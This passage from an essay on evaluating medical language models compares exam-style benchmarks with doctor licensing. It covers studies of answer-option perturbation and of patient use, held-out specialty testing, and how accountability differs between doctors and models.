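A language model may have seen the exam questions, or close copies, during training. Its abilities can also be uneven in ways that examiners do not expect. Suhana Bedi and colleagues (2025) took 68 medical exam questions and replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers". Accuracy fell by 9 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. A doctor who had worked out the diagnosis would probably lose much less. A model that reasons in writing had the smallest fall, and current models may do better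 still, but the experiment shows that an ordinary score can overstate how well a model will do on a slightly different task.

An exam also doesn't test how well people can use a model. In a randomised study of 1,298 British adults published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford found that language models working alone identified a relevant condition in 95% of written scenarios. Members of the public who used the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than a control group. Some left out important details, and others did not recognise the right suggestion among several. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a benchmark without users could not reveal this problem in any model.

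In other respects examiners can learn more about a model than about a doctor. A frozen model does not tire or forget, so they can give it 100,000 cases, repeat each one 50 times, and change a single fact to see how the output changes. They could also test the disputed inference from a benchmark score to general competence. A manufacturer could keep all skin and kidney cases out of development, much as Daedalean tested its network on runways that were not in its training data. Examiners could then use the benchmark score from the other specialties to predict the results on the skin and kidney cases. A large gap between the predicted and actual results would show that the score did not measure general competence.

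Passing also has different consequences for a doctor and a model. A doctor with a blind spot harms some of that doctor's own patients, and a colleague may notice. A model repeats the same blind spot in every clinic that uses it, although the manufacturer can also correct it everywhere at once. Doctors have a personal reason to be careful because a licensing board can suspend them. A model has no licence, so any penalty has to fall on a company or a clinician. Aviation examines pilots and certifies software by different methods. The FDA's proposal is closer to software certification than the comparison with doctors suggests, because it would add clinical studies and monitoring to the exam and repeat the benchmarks when the model changes.
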